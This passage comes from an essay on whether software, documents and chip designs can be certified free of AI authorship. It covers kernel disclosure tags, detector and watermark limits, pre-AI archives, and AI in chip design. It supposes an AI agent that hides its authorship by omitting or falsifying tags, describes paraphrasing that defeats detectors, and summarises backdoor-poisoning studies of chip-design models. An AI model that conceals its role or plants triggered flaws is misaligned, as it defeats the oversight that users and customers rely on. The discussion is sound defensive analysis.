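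The second reason is the one that matters for certification, but most of the discussion was about reviewing new patches, not searching old ones. Some maintainers wanted to know about AI help so they could decide how to review a patch. For that purpose, what the model did matters more than its name. David Hildenbrand complained that a tag did not show how a contributor had used AI, and that a missing tag left him unsure whether they had used it at all. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had taught an AI agent to list its tasks in the tag, such as design, code and tests. In reply to a similar suggestion, Brauner said that information useful mainly during review did not belong in the permanent history.

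Enforcement was also a problem. Vlastimil Babka pointed out that a contributor who left out the tag could deny having used AI. Theodore Ts'o noted that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were not public. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 per cent of the total. He thought the developers should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

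On 22 July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put Brauner's change on a branch but hesitated to apply it without a consensus. He also said at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. The shorter form seems to have taken effect, since Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes the tag in use in October as "Assisted-by: LLM".

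By then Levin was proposing to remove the requirement. About 10 per cent of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to that point had the tag, and developers believed the real use of AI was much higher. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had asked colleagues in July to keep the tag because it was already useful for many of his patches, but in October he supported its removal. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the decision as made, though Linuxiac noted a day later that nobody had merged the change. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they now want that information in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, rather than the changelog.

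### Searching for one model's code

Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that one version of a model had been adding a subtle flaw to the code it wrote. With the original tag, a search of the kernel's history for that version would list every commit that declared it. With the shorter tag, the search would return every commit with declared AI help, roughly 1,850 in Linux 7.3 alone, and investigators could not tell which ones involved the suspect model. Without any tag, they would have to find cover letters in old mailing-list archives and match each one to the commits that followed, and a cover letter might not name the model. LPAR objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused serious defects.

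The loss is smaller than it looks, because even the original tag would have found only the commits whose contributors complied, which may have been a small minority of those made with AI help. A search that found no tagged commits would not have shown that the model had contributed nothing.

The tag is least reliable for the kind of AI that a certificate is meant to exclude. Levin's documentation instructed AI assistants to follow the rules, so the agent that wrote the code might also write the tag. An agent working against its users could omit the tag or name a different model.

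The tag also records only help with writing a patch, so it would not normally record the indirect influence of AI review. Posch reports that the kernel project has secured a budget for such review and runs several leading models on each patch.

### Rules in other projects

LLVM, the project that develops the Clang compiler, lets contributors use any tool but requires a human in the loop. Contributors must read and review everything an AI has generated before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. LLVM therefore bans agents that post or act without human approval, except for a bot that maintains some build files. Contributors should also label any contribution that contains a substantial amount of generated content. The labels are meant to help reviewers, "and not to track which parts of LLVM are generated".

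LLVM's maintainers don't have to prove that a contributor used AI. If a submission seems to break the policy, they use a standard reply to ask the contributor why it is worth reviewing. They can then label it "extractive", meaning that it takes more of the project's effort than it is worth, and ask moderators to lock the discussion. This is a sensible way to handle careless submissions, but it would not catch a well-written patch if the contributor didn't disclose that an AI wrote it.

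Some projects ban AI-written material. In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, another Linux distribution, forbade any contribution created with the help of AI language tools. The NetBSD operating system project presumes that AI-generated code is tainted and requires its developers to get written approval before adding any. Both projects rely largely on contributors to comply. A ban may reduce the amount of AI-written code, but it also gives anyone who uses AI anyway a reason to hide it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejects such bans. According to Linuxiac, he thinks it matters whether developers understand their code, not which tools they used.

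Debian has not set a general rule on AI-generated contributions. LWN headlined its report on the project's March 2026 debate "Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions". Debian therefore has no common rule to enforce across the project, and a package with no AI declaration may come from someone who was never asked for one.

Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, calls disclosure a moral imperative. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* describes the fullest form of disclosure. It asks contributors to record which AI system they used, its version and how it helped, in a machine-readable form in the commit history. The kernel had something close to this and then gave it up. The recommendations are not binding, and the Conservancy also supports projects that refuse all AI contributions.

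The Conservancy also advises contributors to keep their prompts and notes and archive them as if they were part of the source code. An investigator could learn from such a log what a contributor asked for but, as with OpenFab's records, could seldom use it to repeat the work. In *Preferred form of modification*, a comment on LWN's Debian report, excors (2026) explained that a coding assistant combines several model sessions with web searches, files and the user's replies, so the original prompt is only a small part of the input. Another reader added that a model given the same random seed will repeat its output only if the software and hardware are also the same.

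### A census of 180 million repositories

Researchers can also look for traces that AI tools leave without anyone having to declare them. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive called World of Code, which indexes more than 180 million repositories. They looked for four kinds of trace, and checked the results by labelling 495 items by hand. The last column gives the share of the hand-checked matches from April 2026 that were correct:

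| Trace | Example | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits from its own account | OpenHands | 100% |
| The commit message contains a standard phrase | "Generated by Replit" | 90.5% |
| The developer's name has a suffix | "(aider)" | 86.8% |
| The project contains a settings file for the tool | CLAUDE.md | 92.0% |

Some of the mistakes had simple causes, such as a pattern meant to find Anthropic's model that also matched human programmers named Claude. For settings files, a correct match shows only that the file is genuine, and a project can add such a file without ever using the tool.

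The researchers found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the October 2025 snapshot. Only 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent, came from the agent's own account, the sign most earlier studies had relied on. Nearly all the others had a signature in the commit message.

Other tools leave even fewer traces in commits. By December 2024, 92,276 projects contained a settings file for GitHub Copilot, but the tool left traces in fewer than 0.5 per cent of commits. The researchers found no traces in commits from Cursor or Windsurf, two popular AI code editors. A developer who accepts suggestions in such an editor commits the result under their own name, like any other code.

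Existing traces can also disappear before code reaches the main history. AIDev, a separate census of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project), attributed 814,522 of them to OpenAI's Codex. Khosravani and Mockus searched commits and found only 843 by Codex. They explain that maintainers often squash a pull request into a single commit when they accept it, which erases the agent's name. The commit search recovered only 37 of the 84,704 repositories in which AIDev had found Codex. For Claude Code, by contrast, AIDev missed 79 per cent of the repositories in which the commit search had found it during the same period.

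All these counts are lower bounds on the number of AI-assisted commits. Researchers can estimate how many matches are false by reading a sample of them, but nobody has the complete list of AI-assisted commits needed to estimate how many were missed. The matched commits also vary in how much AI helped. Of the 146 commits correctly matched by message signature, 7 were written by a person who credited the agent as a co-author.

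Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) accepted this limit from the start in a second large study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They wanted to study the quality of AI-written code, so they collected only commits with explicit signs of an AI author. They found about 302,600 such commits in more than 6,000 repositories, and 29 tools that left identifiable traces. They warn that developers often mix AI-written and human-written code, and that using AI may leave no reliable trace.

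In projects with at least one detectable AI commit, such commits rose from 1.6 per cent of activity, excluding ordinary bots, in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that the shares at Anthropic and Google are far higher, and that OpenAI reports a share similar to theirs. AI companies probably use AI more than most volunteers do, so the difference does not measure hidden use. Even so, a customer would have no good grounds for taking 6.7 per cent as the true share.

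### Who discloses when a project asks

Disclosure rates within individual projects are also low. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) examined 19 public scientific projects, 11 of them for quantum computing. They searched pull requests and commit messages from January to September 2026 for statements that a contributor had used AI. They first removed each project's standard template text so that its questions about AI use would not be counted as disclosures.

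The median quantum project had AI disclosures on 0.43 per cent of its pull requests, compared with 4.56 per cent for the median project in the other group. For commits, the medians were 0.57 and 1.54 per cent. All eight of the other projects asked about AI in their pull-request forms, but only three of the 11 quantum projects did. The other projects' higher rate may therefore reflect the question more than any difference in how people worked. Even in the group where every project asked, more than 95 per cent of the median project's pull requests had no disclosure.

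One apparent exception was a project that disclosed AI use on half of its commits in 2026, but a single maintainer had made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use over the project's history. If that maintainer had stopped adding disclosures, the project would have looked almost free of AI, although its code would have been the same.

Li and colleagues also report a survey of people who work with quantum software, in which 715 of 917 respondents (78 per cent) used AI for quantum tasks. The respondents were not necessarily contributors to the 19 projects, and the tasks included reading papers as well as writing code, so the gap between this figure and the disclosure rates does not measure undisclosed use. Still, the gap is so large that rare use of AI is unlikely to explain the low disclosure rates.

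### Judging code and text by style

A classifier can estimate whether AI wrote code or text that has no declaration and no trace of a tool. Khosravani and Mockus describe this method but did not use it. Many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each successive word or symbol is, because model-written text tends to be more predictable than human-written text. Others look for an unusually uniform style or for repeated sequences. Some developers train detectors on deliberately altered samples, because small changes to AI-written code can otherwise hide its origin.

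Detectors for ordinary prose have improved greatly. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023, when it recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas tested several detectors and found that the best commercial one almost never missed AI text or flagged human text in longer passages. But Suh and colleagues reported the same year that existing detectors performed poorly on source code. Their own best model scored 82.55 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

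Even a good detector misjudges many files in a large codebase. Suppose that a codebase has 100,000 files and an AI wrote 2,000 of them. A detector recognises 90 per cent of the AI-written files and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human-written ones. These are assumed rates, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow:

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 |

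The detector flags 6,700 files, and 73 per cent of them are false alarms. Human-written files outnumber AI-written ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate on human-written files produces more false flags than a high detection rate produces correct ones. A project that removed every flagged file would discard 4,900 that people had written and still contain 200 written by AI.

If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 human-written files, it would raise 98 false alarms, which reviewers could easily handle. But it would still miss 200 AI-written files, so a certificate that no AI wrote any of the code would be false.

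The calculation also assumes that the detector makes the same errors on every codebase. Newer models may write differently from those used to train the detector, and many programmers run formatting tools that remove differences in style. An AI could also evade detection by imitating the surrounding code. Paraphrasing can help AI-written prose evade detection too. In a 2023 experiment, Krishna and colleagues used a program to reword AI-written text, and one well-known detector's success rate fell from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent.

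### Watermarks in text

Specifications, manuals and design notes are usually prose, so the maker of an AI system can build it to watermark the ones it writes. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers do not notice but a program can test for.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a scheme in 2023 in which software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the chance that the model picks a green token. The division changes with every token, so no particular word becomes suspiciously common. Google has used a related method, SynthID, in its Gemini models.

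Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, *T* the number of tokens and *g* the number of green ones, the test calculates:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The *z*-score measures how far the count of green tokens is above what chance would produce. If half the vocabulary is green, a person who doesn't know which tokens are green will use about 100 of them in a 200-token passage. If the passage has 140, *z* is about 5.7, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in 100 million.

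A few edits have little effect on this, but thorough paraphrasing has a large one. Suppose someone rewords the passage so that only 80 of its 200 tokens still follow the same token as before. About 56 of those would be green, as would about half of the other 120, for a total of 116. Then *z* is only about 2.3, which more than one in 100 human-written passages would reach by chance. An organisation that tested thousands of documents could not treat such a score as proof.

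Watermarks are also weaker in source code. The software adds a watermark by steering which symbol the model produces next. A comment can be phrased in many ways, but in the code itself the rules of the language often allow only one next symbol. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own computer can also leave the watermark out.

### Signed content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for signed records about images, video, audio and documents. A program that supports the standard attaches a record to each file it makes, stating how it made the file and whether it used AI. The program includes a hash of the content in the record and signs the record, so a reader's software can detect later changes to the content. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the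 file keeps its history.

The credential is much easier to lose than a watermark. Many programs drop it when they convert a file, and a screenshot does not include it. If an engineer copies a paragraph from a signed PDF into a specification, the credential is lost even if the engineer doesn't change a word. Some systems therefore mark images with an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the credential.

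As with TanStack's build attestations, a record with a valid signature may leave out something a customer wants to know. If an engineer retyped a chatbot's answer into a word processor, the record would correctly show that the word processor had not used AI to make the document.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marks must be as reliable and robust as technically feasible. The act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to comply.

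The duty does not apply where an AI system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied. For example, an engineer might use such a system to tidy a specification, and the result would need no mark. The article does not mention source code separately from text.

Organisations that publish AI-generated text have a narrower duty. They must disclose that the text is AI-generated only if it informs the public about matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The rule would not normally cover an internal design document.

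These duties do not ensure that a mark is still present when a document reaches the customer. A provider could comply fully, but if an engineer then rewrote the text in their own words, the finished specification would not contain the mark.

### What a missing mark is worth

A missing mark is evidence of human authorship only to the extent that AI-assisted work gets marked. Suppose that half of the changes in a project had AI help, and that contributors tagged one in five of those. Of every 100 changes, 10 would have a tag, the same rate as in Linux 7.3, while 40 would have had undeclared AI help and 50 would have had none. The chance that an untagged change had AI help would be 44 per cent (40 in 90), only slightly lower than the 50 per cent for all changes.

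The same 10 per cent could also come from a project in which AI helped with one change in ten and contributors always disclosed it. A missing tag would then be excellent evidence that no AI had helped. A reader could not tell the two projects apart by counting tags.

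## Relying on code and documents from before AI tools

An AI cannot have written a file that existed before the AI did. A customer who cannot rely on tags or detectors could therefore accept only material shown to predate capable AI tools. Unlike an authorship label, an early enough date also rules out indirect influence, because the people who wrote the material had no such tool to consult.

### Low-background steel

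Physicists have taken this approach with metal. Steelmaking draws in air, which has carried traces of fallout since the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Fallout in the steel can disturb instruments that measure faint radiation, so some laboratories shield their instruments with older steel. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (Pant, 2025) gives the example of a shielded room in Richland, Washington, containing steel from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana.

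In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, started a website named after this steel. According to The Register (2025), it lists sources of data that people compiled before the AI boom of 2022. Interest in such sources came largely from a worry that AI models may get worse if they learn from other models' output, but such a list is just as useful to somebody who wants software without AI in its history.

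The comparison with steel is limited because nobody has an equivalent of a radiation detector for code. As Pant points out, radioactivity is a physical property that instruments can measure. A physicist can test a piece of steel whatever its age, and manufacturers have produced new steel clean enough for a particle detector. With code, a customer can rely only on the date.

### Three archives of old code

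Graham-Cumming's catalogue includes the Arctic Code Vault. On 2 February 2020, GitHub copied every active public repository, and its partner Piql then wrote the 21 terabytes to 186 reels of film (GitHub, 2020). The film is now stored in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian islands of Svalbard.

The vault is incomplete. GitHub saved only the latest state of each repository's default branch, so releases that developers maintained on other branches may be missing. For most projects, it also left out binaries larger than 100 kilobytes. Some of the vault's contents are newer than the snapshot. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022) lists later additions, including a collection of works about technology, and mentions that the steel vault around the film has AI-generated art etched into it.

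Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, copies repositories from GitHub and many other sites, with their histories, and records when it visited each one. Since 2005, Debian's snapshot archive has kept the source and binary packages that Debian publishes. Users can see which versions were available on a given day and download them.

### Proving that a file is old

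Suppose somebody recorded the hash of a library's source code in 2019. If a customer's copy gives the same hash today, it is the same file, and it must have existed when that person made the record. The customer still has to show that the record itself dates from 2019.

A trusted timestamp is evidence that a file existed by a certain time. The file's owner sends its hash, but not the file itself, to a timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. A dishonest service, or anyone who stole its signing key, could backdate a record. Some services therefore also publish hashes where many people will keep copies, such as in a newspaper or on the Bitcoin blockchain.

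A timestamp issued today proves only that the file exists today, so code whose developers did not request one at the time depends on the archives. Several archives are more convincing than one, because if Debian, Software Heritage and a library with an old installation disc all have the same file, a forger would have had to alter all three copies. For the Arctic vault, the 2 February date comes from GitHub itself, but the Arctic World Archive's *GitHub open source code now stored forever* confirms that the reels went into storage on 8 July, so a cautious customer would use the later date.

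The dates in a repository's own history are much weaker evidence. Git, which most projects use to store their history, takes each commit's date from the contributor's computer, and the contributor can set it to anything. The commit's hash covers the date, so changing the date later would change the hash, but the date may have been false from the start. A newly written project could have a history that appears to go back to 2015. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* likewise argues that date stamps on training data can't be relied on to separate material from before and after 2022, because they are too easy to change.

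A known weakness in Git's hashes does little to help a forger pass off new code as old. Most repositories use an old hash function, SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to construct both files together. A forger would have to match a hash that somebody else had already recorded, and no published attack on SHA-1 can do that.

### Choosing a cut-off

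Many people would choose the release of ChatGPT as the dividing line, but automated writing and coding tools are older:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | The Associated Press describes its automated reports on company earnings |
| July 2019 | The code-completion tool Tabnine adds suggestions from a language model, GPT-2 |
| February 2020 | GitHub takes the Arctic Code Vault snapshot |
| June 2021 | GitHub offers Copilot to testers |
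| April 2022 | LLVM accepts sorting routines found by AlphaDev |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Even the Arctic snapshot may therefore contain a few lines that a language model suggested. That would matter to a customer who wanted no AI-written material at all. A customer worried about sabotage could ignore those lines, because GPT-2 could complete a line of code but could hardly have planned to sabotage a program. Pant calls an article's date useful context, "not an authorship certificate", and that seems right for code written after about 2019.

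AlphaDev shows how AI-derived code can enter a widely used component without attracting much notice. The system, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, searched for faster ways to sort short lists. It built each program one machine instruction at a time and received rewards for correct results and for short or fast programs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers needed 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version.

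Call the three numbers A, B and C. The usual method first puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C, and later computes min(A, B, C), the smallest of the three. But once B ≤ C, the smallest is always min(A, B), so the saving comes from leaving C out of that step.

Mankowitz and colleagues published this in June 2023 and reported that the routines were already in LLVM's C++ library, which has several million users. LLVM's records show that the code was added more than a year before the paper, so a reader who knew only the paper might date it too late. Marco Gelmi of DeepMind submitted *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* for review on 24 January 2022, and a maintainer approved it on 6 April. Gelmi's commit appeared on LLVM's mailing list on 8 April, almost eight months before ChatGPT was released.

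That date does not depend on the commit's own time stamp. The mailing list sent its notice automatically, and Kutenin's blog post *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022) discussed the change on 20 April.

LLVM's reviewers knew that a machine had found the routines, since Gelmi's summary described them as "generated using Reinforcement Learning". But nobody mentioned AlphaDev in the review, which was mostly about speed, naming, tests and which types of data the change should cover. Kutenin had to guess which part the machine had contributed, and he thought that part made little difference to speed. Most of the gain came from avoiding branches (points where the processor has to predict which instruction comes next), which programmers already knew how to do.

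DeepMind's engineers had to express AlphaDev's machine instructions as C++, so even a careful authorship record might list only people. The routines are probably harmless, since three different numbers can arrive in only six orders and a tester can try them all. But they are in a library that developers build into their own programs, and a copy of LLVM's sorting code from 2025 still selects a branchless version for simple types of data. A customer who accepted everything from before ChatGPT would have accepted AI-derived code without knowing it.

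### What freezing costs

Software that nobody updates keeps all its flaws, including those that have since become public. For example, Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs, had a flaw called Log4Shell that let outsiders run their own code on a server. The flaw had been there since 2013 but became public only in December 2021, so a system that used Log4j and was frozen at the date of the Arctic snapshot, in February 2020, would still have it.

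The fix came out about six months after the first testers began using Copilot. Nothing suggests that an AI wrote any of it, but a customer who chose Copilot's arrival as the cut-off would have to reject it. A cut-off at ChatGPT's release would allow the fix, but it would also allow AlphaDev's routines. A cut-off of January 2022 would allow the fix and exclude AlphaDev's routines, but it would also allow anything programmers had written with Copilot by then, and it would exclude fixes for every flaw found later.

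Frozen software also becomes harder to run and rebuild over time. An operating system from 2020 lacks drivers for many later devices, and old machines eventually fail. In the F-Droid study, missing dependencies caused most of the failed rebuilds. In August 2024, NIST finished its first standards for encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers, so software frozen in 2020 cannot include them.

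An old design can also become less secure without anyone changing it, because methods of attack improve. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes using Claude Mythos Preview to find a new attack on a reduced form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack does not threaten AES as used today. But anyone who freezes a system is relying on no later attack succeeding, and AI models are now helping to look for such attacks.

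### Fixes with AI in their history

Freezing software at versions from before AI tools has become riskier because AI is finding old flaws in code that people had already examined closely. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced 12 vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all 12. Three had entered the code between 1998 and 2000 and gone unnoticed through years of audits and automated testing. The developers accepted the system's proposed fixes for five of the 12.

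A copy of OpenSSL from 2019 would pass an age test but still contain the three oldest flaws. An updated copy would be safer against attackers who had read the announcement, but it would contain fixes that came from an AI.

Rewriting those five fixes by hand would remove the direct AI influence but not the indirect influence, because an AI told the developers where to look for those five flaws and for the other seven. To meet Goguen and Meseguer's strict condition, a team would have to ignore the AI's reports and leave the flaws in place. Few customers would want that, which is a good reason not to make the strict condition the goal.

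For a computer connected to the internet, the updated version is almost certainly better. The old version has real, publicly known flaws, while sabotage in a short fix that many people have read is only a possibility. Keeping the old version makes more sense for a machine with one narrow job and no network connection, such as a device that signs documents, because an attacker has fewer ways to reach its flaws.

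Owners of old software can sometimes fix security flaws without a full update. Debian and other distributions routinely apply security fixes to old versions of programs without taking the other changes made since, a practice called backporting. Reviewers then have a few dozen changed lines to read instead of several years of development. Sometimes a flaw can be fixed by removing code. Log4j's developers told users who could not update that they could remove the component responsible for Log4Shell. Such a fix introduces no AI-written code, but it helps only if the owner can do without the feature.

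### Why an old date does not clear a component

People hid malicious code in software long before AI could write any, as Thompson's compiler showed. Published standards can also contain hidden weaknesses. In 2006 NIST published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and the following year two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, but a rule that trusts anything written before AI tools would have accepted it.

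An old component can also be innocent and remain under suspicion for decades, as happened with the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000 for digital signatures. Each of these curves is an equation of the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

where *p* is a fixed prime number. To produce *b*, the designers started with an arbitrary number called a seed and put it through a hash function. Anyone could repeat this calculation, so the designers could not have picked *b* directly. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, without explanation. If the NSA had known of a rare kind of weak curve, it could have tried one seed after another until it found one.

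The best available account came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who recalled hashing a joke something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in 2023, and that year Valsorda offered a reward to anyone who could recover the original phrases, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that an AI model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator, not to phrases. The generator was started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a separate program to repeat the process. For P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The generator produced one 20-byte candidate after another, and the 1,842nd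 was the published seed, a match that would practically never happen by accident with a seed that long.

The discovery limits how much the NSA could have manipulated the choice. Suppose it had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each starting time:

63 million seconds × 16 candidates ≈ 1 billion choices, or about 2³⁰

In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to hide a weakness by choosing among 2⁷⁰ seeds, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the new finding rules out their technique. The process yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the designers published, and nobody knows why they skipped the others. The figure of 16 candidates is meant to allow generously for this.

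Most specialists already trusted the curves, partly because decades of attempts to break them had failed. Suspicion remained despite that record and the curves' age, until it was answered by a specific account of where the seeds came from. An AI supplied that account, but nobody has to trust the AI to accept it, because anyone can start the same generator at the same second and compare the seeds.

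## Checking chip designs and manufactured chips

All the software checks run on chips that the tester has to trust. Like software, a chip begins as text that programs translate in stages, so designers can compare files for much of the process. Manufactured chips are harder to check because nobody can compute the hash of a physical chip.

### From text to silicon

Suppose the maker of the electronic lock wants a chip that compares the typed code with the stored one. An engineer describes the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog, perhaps in one line:

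`assign match = (typed == stored);`

A synthesis program, which plays the part of a compiler, works out which logic gates would have this effect. One kind of gate, XNOR, outputs 1 when its two input bits are equal. If *t* is the typed code, *s* is the stored code and each has four bits, the program could produce

match = XNOR(*t*₃, *s*₃) AND XNOR(*t*₂, *s*₂) AND XNOR(*t*₁, *s*₁) AND XNOR(*t*₀, *s*₀).

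The result is a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Each gate is a standard cell, a small ready-made pattern from a library specific to the factory's manufacturing process. Another program arranges the cells and draws the wires, then saves the shapes for every layer of the chip in a file format called GDSII. The factory turns these shapes into masks, patterned plates that light shines through to print each layer onto the silicon.

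| Stage | Result | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Hardware description code | Simulation, often beside a separate model of the chip |
| Synthesis | Netlist | A program tests whether netlist and code are logically equivalent |
| Layout | GDSII file | Programs compare it with the netlist and with the factory's rules on shapes |
| Mask-making | Masks | The mask maker inspects them against the layout |
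| Manufacture | Chips | Electrical tests, and sometimes microscope images of a few chips |

Every stage of a chip design, up to and including the layout, is stored in files, so the designer can keep a history of changes, publish hashes and sign the final version, as with software. After that, the factory keeps most of the records. Most chip designers own no factory, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) points out, so they send the layout to another company. A signature on the layout proves which file they sent, but not what the factory built from it.

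### Where AI already takes part

Google uses an AI system called AlphaChip for part of the layout stage. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the method to a game. AlphaChip starts with a blank grid, places one component at a time and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It practises on blocks from older chips before working on new ones. Its layouts are in several generations of the TPU, Google's own AI processor, and the chip company MediaTek has adapted the method.

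AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e and 25 in the later Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens up AlphaChip letting researchers train AI on custom chip*. People still do most of the work at both companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology*. Critics have disputed how good the layouts are, and Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reply in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics did not run the method properly. This dispute hardly matters for a certificate, since the layouts are in the chips either way. Moving a block doesn't change its logic, and the routine comparison with the netlist should expose a layout that connected the gates differently.

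AlphaEvolve can change a chip's logic itself. It combines code from language models with evolutionary search, according to its white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, removing bits the circuit did not need. The new circuit had to pass verification that it still worked correctly.

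By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve in TPU design. In a Google DeepMind announcement (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the next generation of TPUs. If experts find a circuit counterintuitive, reading it is probably a poor way to check it, so nearly all the assurance has to come from verification.

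AI agents have also begun to design entire processors. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an agent a 219-word description of a small processor, and the agent produced a finished layout in 12 hours with no further human help. Their company, Verkor, sees a large market for this, since a leading-edge chip normally costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months to bring to market.

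The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the Verilog and tested each module. It then ran programs on a simulation of the RISC-V processor and compared every result with those of Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator. At one point a register held the wrong value, which the agent traced to an instruction that had run when it should have been discarded after a jump.

The simulated processor runs at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the target of 1.6 GHz, and is about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. It exists only as a file, and its layout follows ASAP7, which researchers use as a model of a manufacturing process but no factory runs.

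The agent did not write Spike, so the comparison with Spike is much better evidence than the agent's own review. But the comparison covered only the programs that the agent chose to run. It was a good way to find bugs that affect ordinary programs, but it could have missed hidden behaviour that depended on a rare input.

Other projects quickly followed. *CHIA* (2026) cites a second version of Design Conductor, which built an accelerator for AI models in 80 hours, and *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) is about the autonomous improvement of a more complex processor core that runs instructions out of order. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents wrote and changed the code. In some of the work, GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated and reviewed while a Qwen model did the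 implementation, so a complete authorship record for this small processor would have to cover models from three companies. The project's log records 115 simulations by the worker agents but only four runs on a physical circuit board.

### Corrupted design models

Researchers have shown that poisoned training data can corrupt AI models used to design and check chips. In 2020, Kang Liu and colleagues at New York University studied a neural network that detects parts of a layout likely to print badly. After they poisoned its training data, it worked normally on ordinary layouts but passed faulty ones that contained a particular shape. RTL-Breaker, a 2024 study, found that a language model trained on poisoned examples could write corrupted circuit code when a request contained certain triggers, with little effect on its other code.

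The two experiments show that a model's good record on ordinary designs is weak evidence that it is sound, though neither is evidence that anyone has attacked a real chip this way. The model that writes Verilog is easier to guard against than the one that checks layouts, because people and other programs can examine the Verilog, while a corrupted checker that approves a faulty layout leaves nothing comparable to examine.

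### Why a chip has no equality test

The last step of diverse double-compiling is to check whether two files are identical. Wheeler thinks the method could also apply to hardware, but names a legal and a technical obstacle.

Licensing terms create a legal obstacle to checking chips, because designers buy many of their circuits from suppliers. A company might license a memory controller, for example, and add it to a chip as a finished block. The designer and the factory are typically forbidden by the licence from obtaining details of what is inside. They therefore cannot legally know what the block should contain, so they have nothing to compare the manufactured version with.

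The technical obstacle is that there is no meaningful test of whether two chips are the same. A computer can quickly check whether two binaries are identical, but even untampered chips made from the same masks always differ slightly in their physical details. The tester has to decide which differences matter, and will sometimes be wrong. Close inspection also usually destroys the chip, so the tester has to assume that the chip in use is like the one that was inspected.

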